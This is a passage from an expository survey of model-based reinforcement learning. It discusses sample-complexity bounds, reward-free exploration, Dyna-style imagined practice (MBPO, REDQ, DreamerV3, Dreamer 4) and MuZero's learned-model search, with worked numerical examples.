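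These guarantees also rely on exploration bonuses, while practitioners often use plain Q-learning with simple random exploration. According to *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026), which studies discounted rewards, no one had previously proved a bound on this method's regret or sample complexity.

### Planning on a very rough model

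Exploration makes it hard to see how much data planning itself requires. Theorists remove it by assuming a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, studied the simplest use of such a simulator. The learner samples every state-action pair N times, estimates the transition probabilities from the counts, and computes a policy as if the estimates were exact. With discount factor γ, the total number of samples it needs is of order

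SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

If a problem has 1,000 states and 10 actions, and γ is 0.9 so that no value exceeds 10, then a learner with ε = 2 needs 250 samples per state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 2.5 million samples in all, but the transition function has about ten million free probabilities.

A model built from so few samples can be very inaccurate. For each pair, at least 750 of the 1,000 estimated probabilities are zero. If all next states are in fact equally likely, the absolute errors add up to about 1.56 on average, out of a maximum of 2. Even the tight version of the simulation lemma would then allow a value to be wrong by about 8.8 out of 10.

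But a planner uses the probabilities only to average the values of the possible next states, and the accuracy of that average doesn't depend on how many states there are. The model gets nearly every state's probability wrong, but the errors mostly cancel in the average. Values between 0 and 10 have a standard deviation of at most 5, so the average of 250 samples has a standard error of at most 5/√250, or about 0.32.

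It is enough for the number of samples to grow with the third power of the effective horizon, because the next-state values can't vary enough to cause errors of 0.32 at every step. Their variances along a trajectory, suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the total reward, which is itself bounded. If errors of 0.32 did occur at every step, they could add up to 3.2 over an effective horizon of 10, and the number of samples would have to grow with the fourth power of the horizon.

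The argument about averages holds for values fixed in advance, but a planner computes its values from the same samples and tends to favour actions whose samples were lucky. A proof can protect against this by covering every possible policy at once, but this can increase the number of samples required by a factor of S. Agarwal and colleagues instead analyse an altered model in which the agent can never leave the state in question. The values in this model don't depend on the samples from that state, so the argument about averages applies again.

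Their result separates the data needed for good decisions from the data needed for an accurate model. It doesn't show that only model-based methods are this efficient, because an earlier model-free algorithm, variance-reduced Q-value iteration, had already reached the same rate for ε up to 1. Agarwal and colleagues extended the range to 1/√(1−γ), about 3.2 in the example, and attributed the weaker rates in previous model-based work to the analysis rather than the approach. Plain Q-learning is slower. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a lower bound for it of order SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²), which is larger than the faster rate by a factor of 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

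Later work has mostly refined these results. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) establishes that the minimax rate, including the logarithm, is SA log(SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) up to constants, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that model-based methods are optimal even with very little data, whether the learner has a simulator, explores for itself or receives a fixed set of records. They say it is unknown whether model-free methods can match this at every sample size while still using less memory.

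### Environments in which a model is much cheaper

In the settings above, the environment is an arbitrary table of probabilities, and a model saves at most a few factors of the horizon in the leading term. A model can save more when the transitions follow a simple rule but the values don't.

In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and action. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares two ways to evaluate a fixed policy in this setting. The model-based method fits the linear dynamics and computes the value function from them, while least-squares temporal difference learning fits the value function directly. In the limit of large samples, the model-based method always needs less data to reach the same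 accuracy, by a factor that can be at least as large as the number of state variables.

A rough count suggests why. With ten state variables, the dynamics under a fixed policy have 100 coefficients, and each observed transition gives ten equations, one for each variable. The value function has 55 quadratic coefficients, but each transition gives only one equation for them. Ignoring noise, learning the model therefore takes 10 transitions, while learning the value function takes 55.

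This result compares two particular estimators. In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (2018), Sun and colleagues prove a much larger gap for a class of methods. They use factored environments, in which the state consists of many variables and each one depends on only a few others. With 30 yes-or-no variables that each depend on three, 240 probabilities per action describe the dynamics of about a billion states. A model-based learner that knows which variables depend on which can exploit this structure, while the model-free methods in the proof need exponentially many samples. But the paper defines "model-free" narrowly, as methods that get information about a state only through the values that a set of candidate functions assign to it, so they can't use the variables directly.

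Dong and colleagues found a similar gap in a one-dimensional state space. In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they construct environments whose dynamics consist of a few straight-line pieces, although the best policy has exponentially many pieces and the optimal value function is a fractal. In a simplified example, a position between 0 and 1 doubles at every step, dropping any whole-number part. A graph of the position after one step against the starting position has two straight pieces, and the graph for 20 steps has about a million. If the reward depends on where the agent will be, the value of its starting position depends on all those pieces.

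In these environments, no neural network of polynomial size can represent the optimal Q-values or policy well enough to avoid losing reward, and learning Q-values with a network takes exponentially many samples. An agent that plans with a model when it acts reduces the problem, because it computes the complicated values as it needs them.

All three results rely on compact dynamics and on a learner that can represent them. Model-free methods can have the advantage when, for example, a robot's camera images are very hard to predict but the value of each action is simple. Jin and colleagues say model-free methods became so common partly because they allow values to be specified without specifying a model.

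### A reward that nobody has chosen yet

The amount of data an agent needs changes when it has to explore before it knows the task. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that first collects episodes without seeing any rewards. It then receives an arbitrary reward function and must compute a good policy from those episodes alone, so the same data must suffice for every possible reward function.

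For each state at each step of the episode, the algorithm sets reaching that state at that step as the only goal and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning method to find policies that do so as often as possible. It then collects data by running policies drawn at random from this whole set, builds a model by counting the transitions, and plans with that model whenever a reward is specified. The algorithm needs on the order of S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, plus a term that matters less as ε shrinks.

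They also proved that every method needs at least S²AH²/ε² episodes, even if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. Learning for a single reward known in advance takes only SAH²/ε² episodes. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, S²A is 10 million and SA is 10,000, so preparing for any reward takes about 1,000 times as much data.

A simple example shows where the extra factor comes from. An agent makes one choice and then lands in one of 1,000 final states. All are nearly equally likely, but each action makes some 10% more likely than average and others 10% less likely. With a single known reward, for example 1 in a particular half of the states and 0 in the rest, the agent needs to estimate only one number per action, the chance of landing in the rewarded half. About 100 samples per action are enough to detect a difference of this size.

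If the reward could be on any set of states, the agent has to know which states each action favours. Ignoring constants, detecting a 10% difference in how often one state occurs takes about 100 visits to that state. There are 1,000 final states, so covering them all takes about 100,000 samples per action. The full proof places many such choices in one environment and uses rewards that send the agent to each of them, so the learner has to study every one.

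The theorem about general agents establishes that competence at enough goals determines the transition probabilities, and this lower bound gives the least experience needed to acquire such competence. The two results treat hard-to-reach states differently. Episodes here have a fixed length, so Jin and colleagues can ignore any state that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²). With ε = 1, S = 1,000 and H = 10, that is one episode in 200,000. Ignoring all such states reduces the expected total reward by at most ε/2, because each of the 1,000 states at each of the 10 steps could affect a total reward of at most 10. The learner may know nothing about the transitions from these states. Its model is accurate only in that it predicts the total reward of every policy well from the start of an episode.

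Later work closed the remaining gap in H between the upper and lower bounds for environments whose transition probabilities change during the episode. Ménard and colleagues (2021) gave an algorithm that needs S²AH³/ε² episodes, and *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that no method can do better, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Learning for one known reward in the same setting takes SAH³/ε² episodes, so the difference is again a factor of S.

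### A long list of rewards

Most agents will face many tasks, but not every conceivable one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the data needed to explore once for all rewards with the data needed to learn k tasks separately. Learning k tasks separately takes k times as much data as learning one, so reward-free exploration needs less data when k exceeds roughly S, or 1,000 tasks in the example.

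That comparison assumes that the learner starts again from nothing for each task. If it reuses its data, the cost grows far more slowly. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner with a list of M known rewards can find a good policy for all of them in

SAH³ log M / ε²

episodes, up to further logarithms. For 1,000 rewards, log M is about 7, and for a million it is about 14.

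Their learner keeps one set of transition counts for all the rewards. Before each episode, it plans an optimistic policy for every reward, then picks one reward at random and follows its policy. Occasionally it repeats its recent policies to collect fresh data and uses that data to compute a cautious estimate of the value for each reward. The learner more often picks rewards whose optimistic and cautious estimates are far apart, because it still has a lot to find out about them.

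The logarithm appears because the chance of failure falls exponentially as data accumulate. To keep the overall chance of failure the same with M rewards, the learner must make failure M times less likely for each, which takes only about log M times as much data. The same reasoning explains the factor of S when any reward is possible. Even if each state is either rewarded or not, there are 2ˢ possible rewards, and the logarithm of 2ˢ is proportional to S.

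Chen and Zhang also give a lower bound of order SAH³ min(log M, S)/ε², which covers both cases. Preparing for a list of M rewards takes as much data as preparing for every possible reward only when log M reaches S, which with 1,000 states means about 10⁴³⁴ rewards. An agent can therefore be good at a huge number of tasks with far less data than it would need for all possible tasks, provided the list of tasks doesn't depend on what it observed. If someone chooses each new task after looking at the agent's data, perhaps to exploit its mistakes, the logarithmic guarantee no longer applies.

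Chen and Zhang's bound also contains a large factor, the fourth power of a logarithm, which is about 100,000 for 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 steps, 1,000 rewards, ε = 1 and a 1% chance of failure. The best bounds for a single task contain similar factors, so the ratio of the two data requirements is more informative than either one alone.

The guarantees are weaker when the learner can't see the list while it explores. For lists of moderate length, the bound for Ridel and Cohen's algorithm for this case has the same leading term, SAH³/ε², plus a second term of up to S²AH⁴/ε. In the example with ε = 1, the leading term is 10⁷ episodes and the second is 10¹¹, which is larger than the 10¹⁰-episode bound for reward-free exploration. The second term dominates until ε falls below 1/(SH), or 0.0001. A model-free algorithm from 2020 has a bound of SAH⁵ log M/ε², about 7 × 10⁹ episodes for 1,000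 rewards. This is the smallest of the three bounds at ε = 1, so sharing data between tasks doesn't require a model, though the learner must keep its records until the rewards arrive.

All these counts grow with the number of states, so they are far too large for an agent that sees camera images. Such an agent has to generalise across states, and what it can generalise about matters more when the reward is unknown. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives an efficient algorithm for reward-free exploration when both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear functions of known features of each state and action. If only the optimal Q-values are linear in the features, exploration can take exponentially many samples.

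## Learned models as a source of practice data

When engineers use a learned model to reduce how much real experience an agent needs, they most often have the agent practise on transitions the model predicts. Many of these methods follow Sutton's Dyna (1990). Researchers still disagree about how much of the methods' success comes from the model's predictions and how much from the extra practice.

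### Dyna, step by step

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal version with tables. After every real action, the agent does three things:

1. It updates its Q-values from the real transition, using ordinary Q-learning.
2. It records the transition in its model, a table that lists the reward and next state for each state and action it has tried.
3. It picks an entry from the table at random and makes the same Q-learning update as if that transition had just happened. It might do this ten times before acting again.

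Suppose a robot drives down a corridor of five squares and gets a reward of 1 at the end. All its values start at zero, and its learning rate is 1. On the first trip, only the last move changes a value, because only that move earns a reward. With plain Q-learning, the value spreads back one square per trip, so the first square gets a nonzero value on the fifth trip. A Dyna agent has all five transitions in its table after one trip. If it picks transitions to update at random, it needs 20 updates on average to carry the value back to the start. At ten updates per real step, it can finish early in the second trip.

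Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, report a larger example, a maze in which Q-learning took 531,000 real steps to reach an optimal policy and Dyna took 62,000. Dyna saved this experience by doing nearly six times as much computation, with about three million updates compared with Q-learning's 531,000.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that repetition can also reinforce a wrong value many times if the table contains a wrong transition.

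### What imagined transitions can add

Researchers often call the model's predictions imagined transitions. A model learned only from the agent's own experience can't supply new facts about the environment. In the corridor, the model only stores the transitions the agent has experienced, and Dyna learns faster because it uses each one more than once.

An agent can get extra practice from its past experience without a learned model. In experience replay, a standard part of many model-free methods, the agent stores real transitions in a buffer and keeps training on them. A model offers more than replay only if it predicts something that isn't in the buffer.

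A neural network can generalise to actions that are not in its training data. If a robot has driven up a ramp at half speed and at full speed, a network may predict what would happen at three-quarters speed. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adds that the model can predict the results of actions that the agent's current policy would choose. The replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience, mostly holds actions chosen by older, worse policies.

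However, a network that learns Q-values also generalises, so it would give some value for three-quarters speed without a model. The model's predictions are useful only where the model generalises better than the Q-network. That is plausible when the environment follows a simpler rule than the Q-values do, as in the theoretical examples where a model saves the most data.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

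To find out whether the predictions help, researchers should give both agents the same amount of real data, including any human recordings. Both should make the same number of updates per real step, since extra updates can speed up learning by themselves. They should also use similar amounts of computation, counting both training and running the model, and have networks of similar size, because larger networks sometimes need less data. Researchers should tune both agents equally carefully for the amount of data available.

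These conditions can conflict. An agent with a model has an extra network to train, so it uses more computation than an agent without one when both make the same number of updates. Which condition matters most also depends on the purpose. The owner of an expensive robot may be willing to pay for more computation to avoid a few hundred falls, regardless of why the method works.

In a maze where every move has a fixed result, a model-free agent that replayed its stored transitions could have made the same updates as Dyna, so the maze comparison does not show that those updates require a learned model.

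### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) kept rollouts short in *When to Trust Your Model* because model errors compound over long ones. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), picks a real state from the agent's stored experience and uses the model to predict what would happen over the next k steps under the current policy. A model-free method, soft actor-critic (SAC), then learns from these predictions. The model is a set of neural networks, each of which predicts a range of outcomes. MBPO picks one network at random for each prediction, which makes it harder for the agent to exploit the errors of any single network.

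Janner and colleagues also derived a limit on how much worse a policy can do in reality than in these branched rollouts. The gap is at most

2R × [ γᵏ⁺¹c/(1−γ)² + γᵏc/(1−γ) + kε/(1−γ) ]

Here R is the largest reward, c measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε is the model's error in the states the current policy visits. Extending a rollout from k steps to k + 1 reduces the first two terms by a total of γᵏc/(1−γ) and increases the third by ε/(1−γ), so the extra step helps only if ε is less than γᵏc. With γ = 0.99, c = 0.1 and ε = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If ε falls to 0.05, the best length is 69 steps, and if ε is 0.1 or more, the agent should not use the model.

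Engineers measure a model's error on data from the old policy. Without an assumption about how well the model generalises, the proof has to add 2c to that error, where c is a bound on how much the policy has changed. The total is always greater than c, so the best rollout length is always zero. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how fast the error grows as the policy changes. They found that the error grows more slowly when the model has more training data, and used this to justify short rollouts.

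In tests on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, MBPO did as well on Ant, a four-legged robot, after 300,000 simulator steps as the model-free algorithm SAC did after three million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, single-step rollouts of the learned model kept much of the benefit, although gradually lengthening them from 1 to 15 steps worked best. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies.

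MBPO makes 20 to 40 updates per real step, while SAC normally makes one. To check whether this explained the difference, Janner and colleagues ran SAC on Hopper with as many updates as MBPO but no imagined data. It learned only slightly faster than usual. They concluded that the model was helping, since imagined data reduces the risk of overfitting to a small buffer. However, they did not adapt SAC to make good use of the extra updates.

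### Stored experience as a model

In the same month, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) argued in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that a replay buffer is itself a limited kind of model. For a state and action the agent has already tried, it returns what really happened next. In a deterministic environment, a perfect learned model could do no better, and an imperfect one would do worse. They therefore expected replay to work at least as well as a learned model when the model is used only to generate transitions from observed states for an otherwise model-free learner.

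The argument is strongest when the model simulates actions the agent has already tried. MBPO also starts from observed states, but it uses the model to predict the results of new actions, which aren't in the buffer. Whether those predictions are good enough to help is an empirical question.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also show that imagined transitions can make learning unstable, even if the model is perfect. Their example has two states, a discount factor of 0.99 and no rewards, so both states' true values are zero. The agent estimates these values as w and 2w. Suppose every step leads to either state with equal probability, so the discounted average value of the next state is 1.485w. An update from the first state raises its estimate from w towards 1.485w, which also raises the next target. An update from the second state lowers its estimate. If the agent starts more than about 68% of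 its imagined transitions from the first state, the increases outweigh the decreases and w grows without limit. Uniform replay of complete episodes avoids this, because the distribution of states it updates matches the transitions it replays.

Van Hasselt and colleagues ran their main experiment on 26 Atari games. SimPLe, a method that Kaiser and colleagues published in 2019, had learned each game from about 100,000 real interactions, or two hours of play, by training its policy entirely inside a learned simulator. It had easily beaten Rainbow, a model-free method that uses replay, but Rainbow's standard settings were suited to 50 million interactions. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed those settings so that Rainbow trained after every interaction instead of every fourth, started using its replay buffer earlier, and learned from rewards over 20 steps instead of 3.

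The adjusted Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It beat SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. Both agents had the same amount of real data, but SimPLe used more updates and computation. It trained on 15.2 million transitions from its simulator, while Rainbow replayed 3.2 million real ones. Tuning may have favoured Rainbow, because its designers already knew the score they had to beat. The two agents also used different learning methods, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator. It does show that much of SimPLe's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a badly tuned baseline.

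Van Hasselt and colleagues suggested that a model is better used to look ahead from the current state to choose an action, or to predict backwards from a real state to one that might have preceded it. If a backward prediction is wrong, the agent updates a state that may not exist, which does less harm than giving a real state the wrong value. In a small grid of rooms, the agent learned faster with backward prediction than with forward prediction.

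### Twenty updates without a model

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, examined why SAC can't simply make 20 updates per step. They found that this many updates made its errors in estimating values large and uneven. Uneven errors can change which action the agent chooses, whereas an equal error for every action does no harm because the best action still looks best.

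Overestimates are a problem because an agent tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated. Suppose two actions are each worth 1, and the agent's estimate of each is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates averages 1.05. If the agent trains on it, its next estimates start too high. If the agent instead makes two independent estimates for each action and uses the lower one, the estimate for the action that looks better averages about 0.99.

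SAC already uses the lower of two estimates. The new method, REDQ, uses only real data and trains ten Q-networks. For each update, it picks two of them at random and uses the lower of their estimates. It chooses actions by the average of all ten, which evens out their errors.

Chen and colleagues compared REDQ with MBPO on the four hardest tasks in the MuJoCo set, with 20 updates per real step for both. On average, REDQ scored 1.4 times as high as MBPO halfway through training and 1.1 times as high at the end. REDQ had 26% to 70% as many parameters as MBPO, which took about 75% longer to run. Chen and colleagues used MBPO's own code and recommended settings, so this is one of the fairest comparisons available, though each REDQ update trains ten Q-networks where SAC trains two. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as computationally intensive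 and tries to use fewer networks.

REDQ weakens the conclusion that Janner and colleagues drew from their test on Hopper. SAC with 20 updates had failed because its value estimates became unreliable, and REDQ fixed this without a model. The model may still have helped MBPO, perhaps by keeping the value estimates stable, but it wasn't necessary for learning these tasks from so little data.

Many experiments don't include a comparison with a data-efficient model-free method like REDQ. In *Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning Modeling and Control of Non-linear Dynamics* (2025), a model-free method called TD3 learned faster with 400 imagined rollouts in its buffer, and faster still with 800, though all versions reached nearly the same final reward. The baseline was TD3 without imagined rollouts, so the experiment shows that adding them saves data, but not that it saves more than REDQ would.

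### Success on one benchmark, failure on another

MBPO earned its reputation on OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard environments. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) also tested it on the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same MuJoCo simulator and includes similar walking and hopping robots. MBPO with one-step rollouts consistently beat SAC on six Gym tasks. With the same settings, it never improved on a random policy in six of 15 Control Suite tasks, while SAC learned all six. Aligned Latent Models, another Dyna-style method, also failed on those six tasks but succeeded without its imagined data.

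The paper's conclusion that imagined data made performance worse on all 15 tasks is too strong, because the paper also describes tasks where MBPO matched SAC. MBPO's complete failures on other tasks are clear enough. On two of those tasks, the researchers tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs, and none worked consistently.

Model error explains part of the problem. On the Gym tasks, the model's error settled well below 25% of the size of the quantity it was predicting. The error settled above 100% on the failed hopping tasks and above 25% on the other failed tasks. The agent did worse as it used more imagined data.

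The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator, so that every imagined transition was correct. MBPO improved on tasks where it had previously failed completely, but in four of the six tasks it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC. Accurate predictions were therefore not enough to make the extra practice worthwhile. MBPO's value estimates were often badly wrong, and its networks seemed to lose their ability to learn. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks helped MBPO beat ordinary SAC on two tasks with a four-legged robot, but SAC with the same resets did even better.

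The number of updates SAC made per step is unclear. The list of settings gives 20 for both methods, but the text gives one for SAC and 20 for MBPO. If SAC made 20, the imagined data is the only important difference between the methods. If it made one, MBPO's extra updates may have caused some of the damage, as extra updates did when Chen and colleagues tested SAC with 20. The searches over settings don't resolve this, because they varied the model's size and training but not the number of updates.

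The two collections also differ in their physics, rewards and rules for ending an episode, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found no single difference that explains the results. They do point to one Dyna-style method that does very well on the Control Suite.

### DreamerV3

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes DreamerV3, an agent that learns from trajectories simulated by its world model. The model compresses each observation into a short code and predicts later codes, rewards and whether the episode will continue. Starting from codes of real observations, the agent uses the model to simulate trajectories of 16 steps. An actor network learns from these trajectories which actions to take, and a critic network estimates rewards beyond the sixteenth step. In the real environment, the agent chooses actions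 with the actor alone, without looking ahead.

Hafner and colleagues used one configuration of DreamerV3 for more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. According to their earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), DreamerV3 outperformed PPO, a widely used model-free method, in every domain and also beat many specialised methods. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, it did better after 100 million frames than two model-free agents did after a billion steps, though those agents weren't designed to save data.

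The best-known result is in Minecraft, where a player has to find or make a sequence of 12 items to obtain a diamond. DreamerV3 was the first method to do this without human recordings or a series of easier training tasks. Every agent trained with it found diamonds within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of game time and took nine days on one graphics processor. Several strong competing methods got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. As in some earlier work, the researchers changed how the agent breaks blocks, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one.

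These comparisons are strongest on tuning, because Hafner and colleagues kept DreamerV3's settings fixed, while many of its rivals had settings designed for one benchmark. The effects of updates and network size are harder to judge. They report that DreamerV3 needs less real data when it makes more updates per step or has a larger network, so differences in either could account for part of its lead. On the 18 Control Suite tasks without images, they name D4PG, DMPO and MPO as model-free rivals, but not REDQ or SAC with resets.

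The results are good evidence that an agent with a learned model can master very different tasks without retuning, but weaker evidence that imagined practice is the reason. When the researchers stopped individual training signals from shaping the agent's codes, the signal for reconstructing observations mattered most. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning to represent images well, which an agent could do without practising on imagined data.

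### Practice inside recorded data

Dreamer 4 learns to play Minecraft without practising in the game itself. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train a world model on recorded videos of play. They then teach it to predict the recorded players' actions and rewards for each task, which gives the agent a policy that imitates the players. Finally, the agent practises inside the model and learns from predicted rewards. The world model stays fixed during this stage, and a penalty keeps the new policy close to the imitating one. The penalty matters because the agent can't check a promising but false prediction against the real game.

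Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, after learning from recordings alone. Using a hundredth of the data, it did substantially better than the offline version of VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that imitates human players. Only Dreamer 4 practises in a learned model, but the two agents also differ in their networks and training methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much the imagined practice contributed.

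The world model can also learn from video that doesn't record the player's actions, and needs only a small amount of video with actions to learn what each action does. The argument that replay is as good as a model assumes that both learn from the same experience. Q-learning can use a transition only if the data includes the action that caused it, so a model that learns from video without actions can provide information that a replay buffer can't. The policy still has to learn from recordings that include actions before it starts to practise.

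## Learned models for representation and look-ahead

A learned model can help an agent that never trains on imagined transitions. To predict what follows each action, a network must develop internal features that capture how the environment behaves, and the agent can learn values or a policy from those features. Prediction gives the network a training signal at every step, even when rewards are rare. An agent can also use the model while it acts, to compare possible futures before choosing a move. Either use is possible without the other, so experiments can try to measure their benefits separately.

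### How MuZero searches and learns

MuZero looks ahead with a model that predicts only what its search uses. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three functions that make up this model. The representation function turns recent observations, such as an Atari screen, into a hidden state, a large array of numbers. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy.

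Before it moves, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures:

1. It encodes the current observations as the hidden state at the root of the tree.
2. Starting at the root, it repeatedly follows the action with the highest score until it reaches one it has not yet tried at that point in the tree.
3. The dynamics function predicts the reward and the hidden state that follow this action. The prediction function supplies a policy and a value for the new state.
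4. MuZero adds up the discounted rewards along the path and the discounted value at its end, and uses the total to update the average return of each action on the path.

Suppose the path has two moves with predicted rewards of 0 and 1, the final state has a predicted value of 5, and γ is 0.9. The total is then 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.95. Each pass through steps 2 to 4 is one simulation. MuZero runs 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari.

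In simplified form, the score in step 2 is

Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the action's average return so far, p is the probability the policy gives the action, N is the number of simulations that have passed through this state, n is the number of those that took the action, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and 25 simulations have passed through the state. Action A was taken in 20 of them and has an average return of 0.5 and a probability of 0.7, while action B was taken in 5 and has an average return of 0.45 and a probability of 0.3. A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.70, so the search tries B next even though A has the higher average return.

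When the search ends, MuZero picks a move at random, with each move's probability proportional to its visit count. If 28 of the 50 simulations visited move B, MuZero plays it with probability 0.56, compared with 0.3 under the policy before the search.

To train, MuZero takes a stored stretch of play, encodes the first observation, and applies the dynamics function five times with the actions it took. It adjusts all three functions to reduce three errors at each step. The predicted reward should match the reward received, and the predicted policy should match the proportions from the search, which are 0.44 and 0.56 in the example. The predicted value should match the final result in board games. In Atari, it should match the rewards of the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that search improves the training targets,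 and that training on them improves later searches.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, has the rules of these games built in. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The best earlier model-free agent, R2D2, had reached 1,921% with almost twice as much data.

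Schrittwieser and colleagues tested what search contributed by training the same kind of network on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning and no search. This version did as well as R2D2, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. After training on Atari, however, MuZero played well using its policy alone, and extra simulations helped only slightly, up to about 100. Longer searches helped much more in Go, where MuZero with ten seconds per move matched a search that used the true rules, although it had trained with about a tenth of a second per move.

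### Where the search helps

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated three uses of MuZero's search: computing training targets, choosing moves during training, and choosing moves in the final test. The study ran variants on two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man with changeable mazes, Sokoban, Go on a small board, and three simulated control tasks. Variants that didn't use search to compute targets looked only one step ahead, and those that didn't use it to choose moves followed the learned policy. Scores in the table are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

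| Where the agent uses the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Moves during training | 66.7% |
| Training targets and moves during training | 90.3% |
| Training targets, moves during training and moves in the final test | 100% |

Search during training closed about four fifths of the gap between the weakest variant and the full agent. It helped partly because better moves led the agent to more useful experience. Search during the final test made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum.

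These figures don't compare MuZero with a model-free agent, because even the weakest variant trains a model and uses it to look one step ahead. They also don't show how much search reduces the data needed for training, because Hamrick and colleagues measured performance after a large, fixed amount of training.

Searching only two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable performance, even in Sokoban and Go. More simulations helped up to a point, but too many made several agents perform worse. When trained agents used 625 simulations per move in the final test, their median reward was 4.7 percentage points lower than that of agents using the normal number, possibly because model errors compounded.

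A perfect model didn't help much either. When Hamrick et al. let trained agents search with the real simulator, the median gain was only about two points. Performance collapsed, even with the simulator, when they used breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of how likely the policy is to choose it. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and picking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy without search. The simulator's predictions were correct, so the errors came from the learned values, which were unreliable for moves the agent seldom made. He et al. later found a similar weakness in MuZero's model.

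Hamrick and colleagues tested whether planning helps in unfamiliar situations by training Pac-Man agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and testing them on new ones. Searching with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Searching with the simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes directly. Hamrick and colleagues argue that search fails in a new situation if the values and policy that guide it don't generalise, and that if they do generalise, the agent may not need a model. Some planners use neither learned values nor a learned policy, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

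### Prediction without planning

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea that a model is useful mainly for the features it produces. In their agent, MR.Q, one network turns each observation into a code of 512 numbers, and another combines this code with an action. From the combined code, a linear layer predicts the reward, the code of the next state and whether the episode will end. During training, the agent repeats this prediction for five steps along recorded actions and adjusts the codes to reduce the errors. Separate networks then learn values and a policy from the codes, using only real transitions and no search.

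The design draws on a result about linear value functions, which estimate values as a weighted sum of fixed features. For these functions, temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, settles on the same weights an agent would get by fitting a linear model to the same data and adding up the rewards the model predicts. For example, a robot drives from square 1 to square 2 and then to its charger, where it gets a reward of 1. Its only feature is the square's number, with 0 for the charger.

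The best linear model predicts that the next reward and the next feature will each be 0.4 times the current feature. With γ = 0.9, the predicted rewards add up to 0.4/(1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.625 times the feature, giving the two squares values of 0.625 and 1.25. Temporal-difference learning gives the same values. Both methods are wrong, since the true values are 0.9 and 1, and only a better feature would help. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that if the features predict rewards and later features accurately, the values will be accurate. MR.Q departs from this theory by using a nonlinear value function, which worked far better in their tests.

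Fujimoto et al. (2025) compared MR.Q with DreamerV3, which trains its policy on imagined trajectories, and with TD-MPC2, which plans when it acts. TD-MPC2's model (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) predicts compressed states without reconstructing the observations. Before each move, the agent uses this model to search for a good short sequence of actions. TD-MPC2 performed well on 104 control tasks with the same settings.

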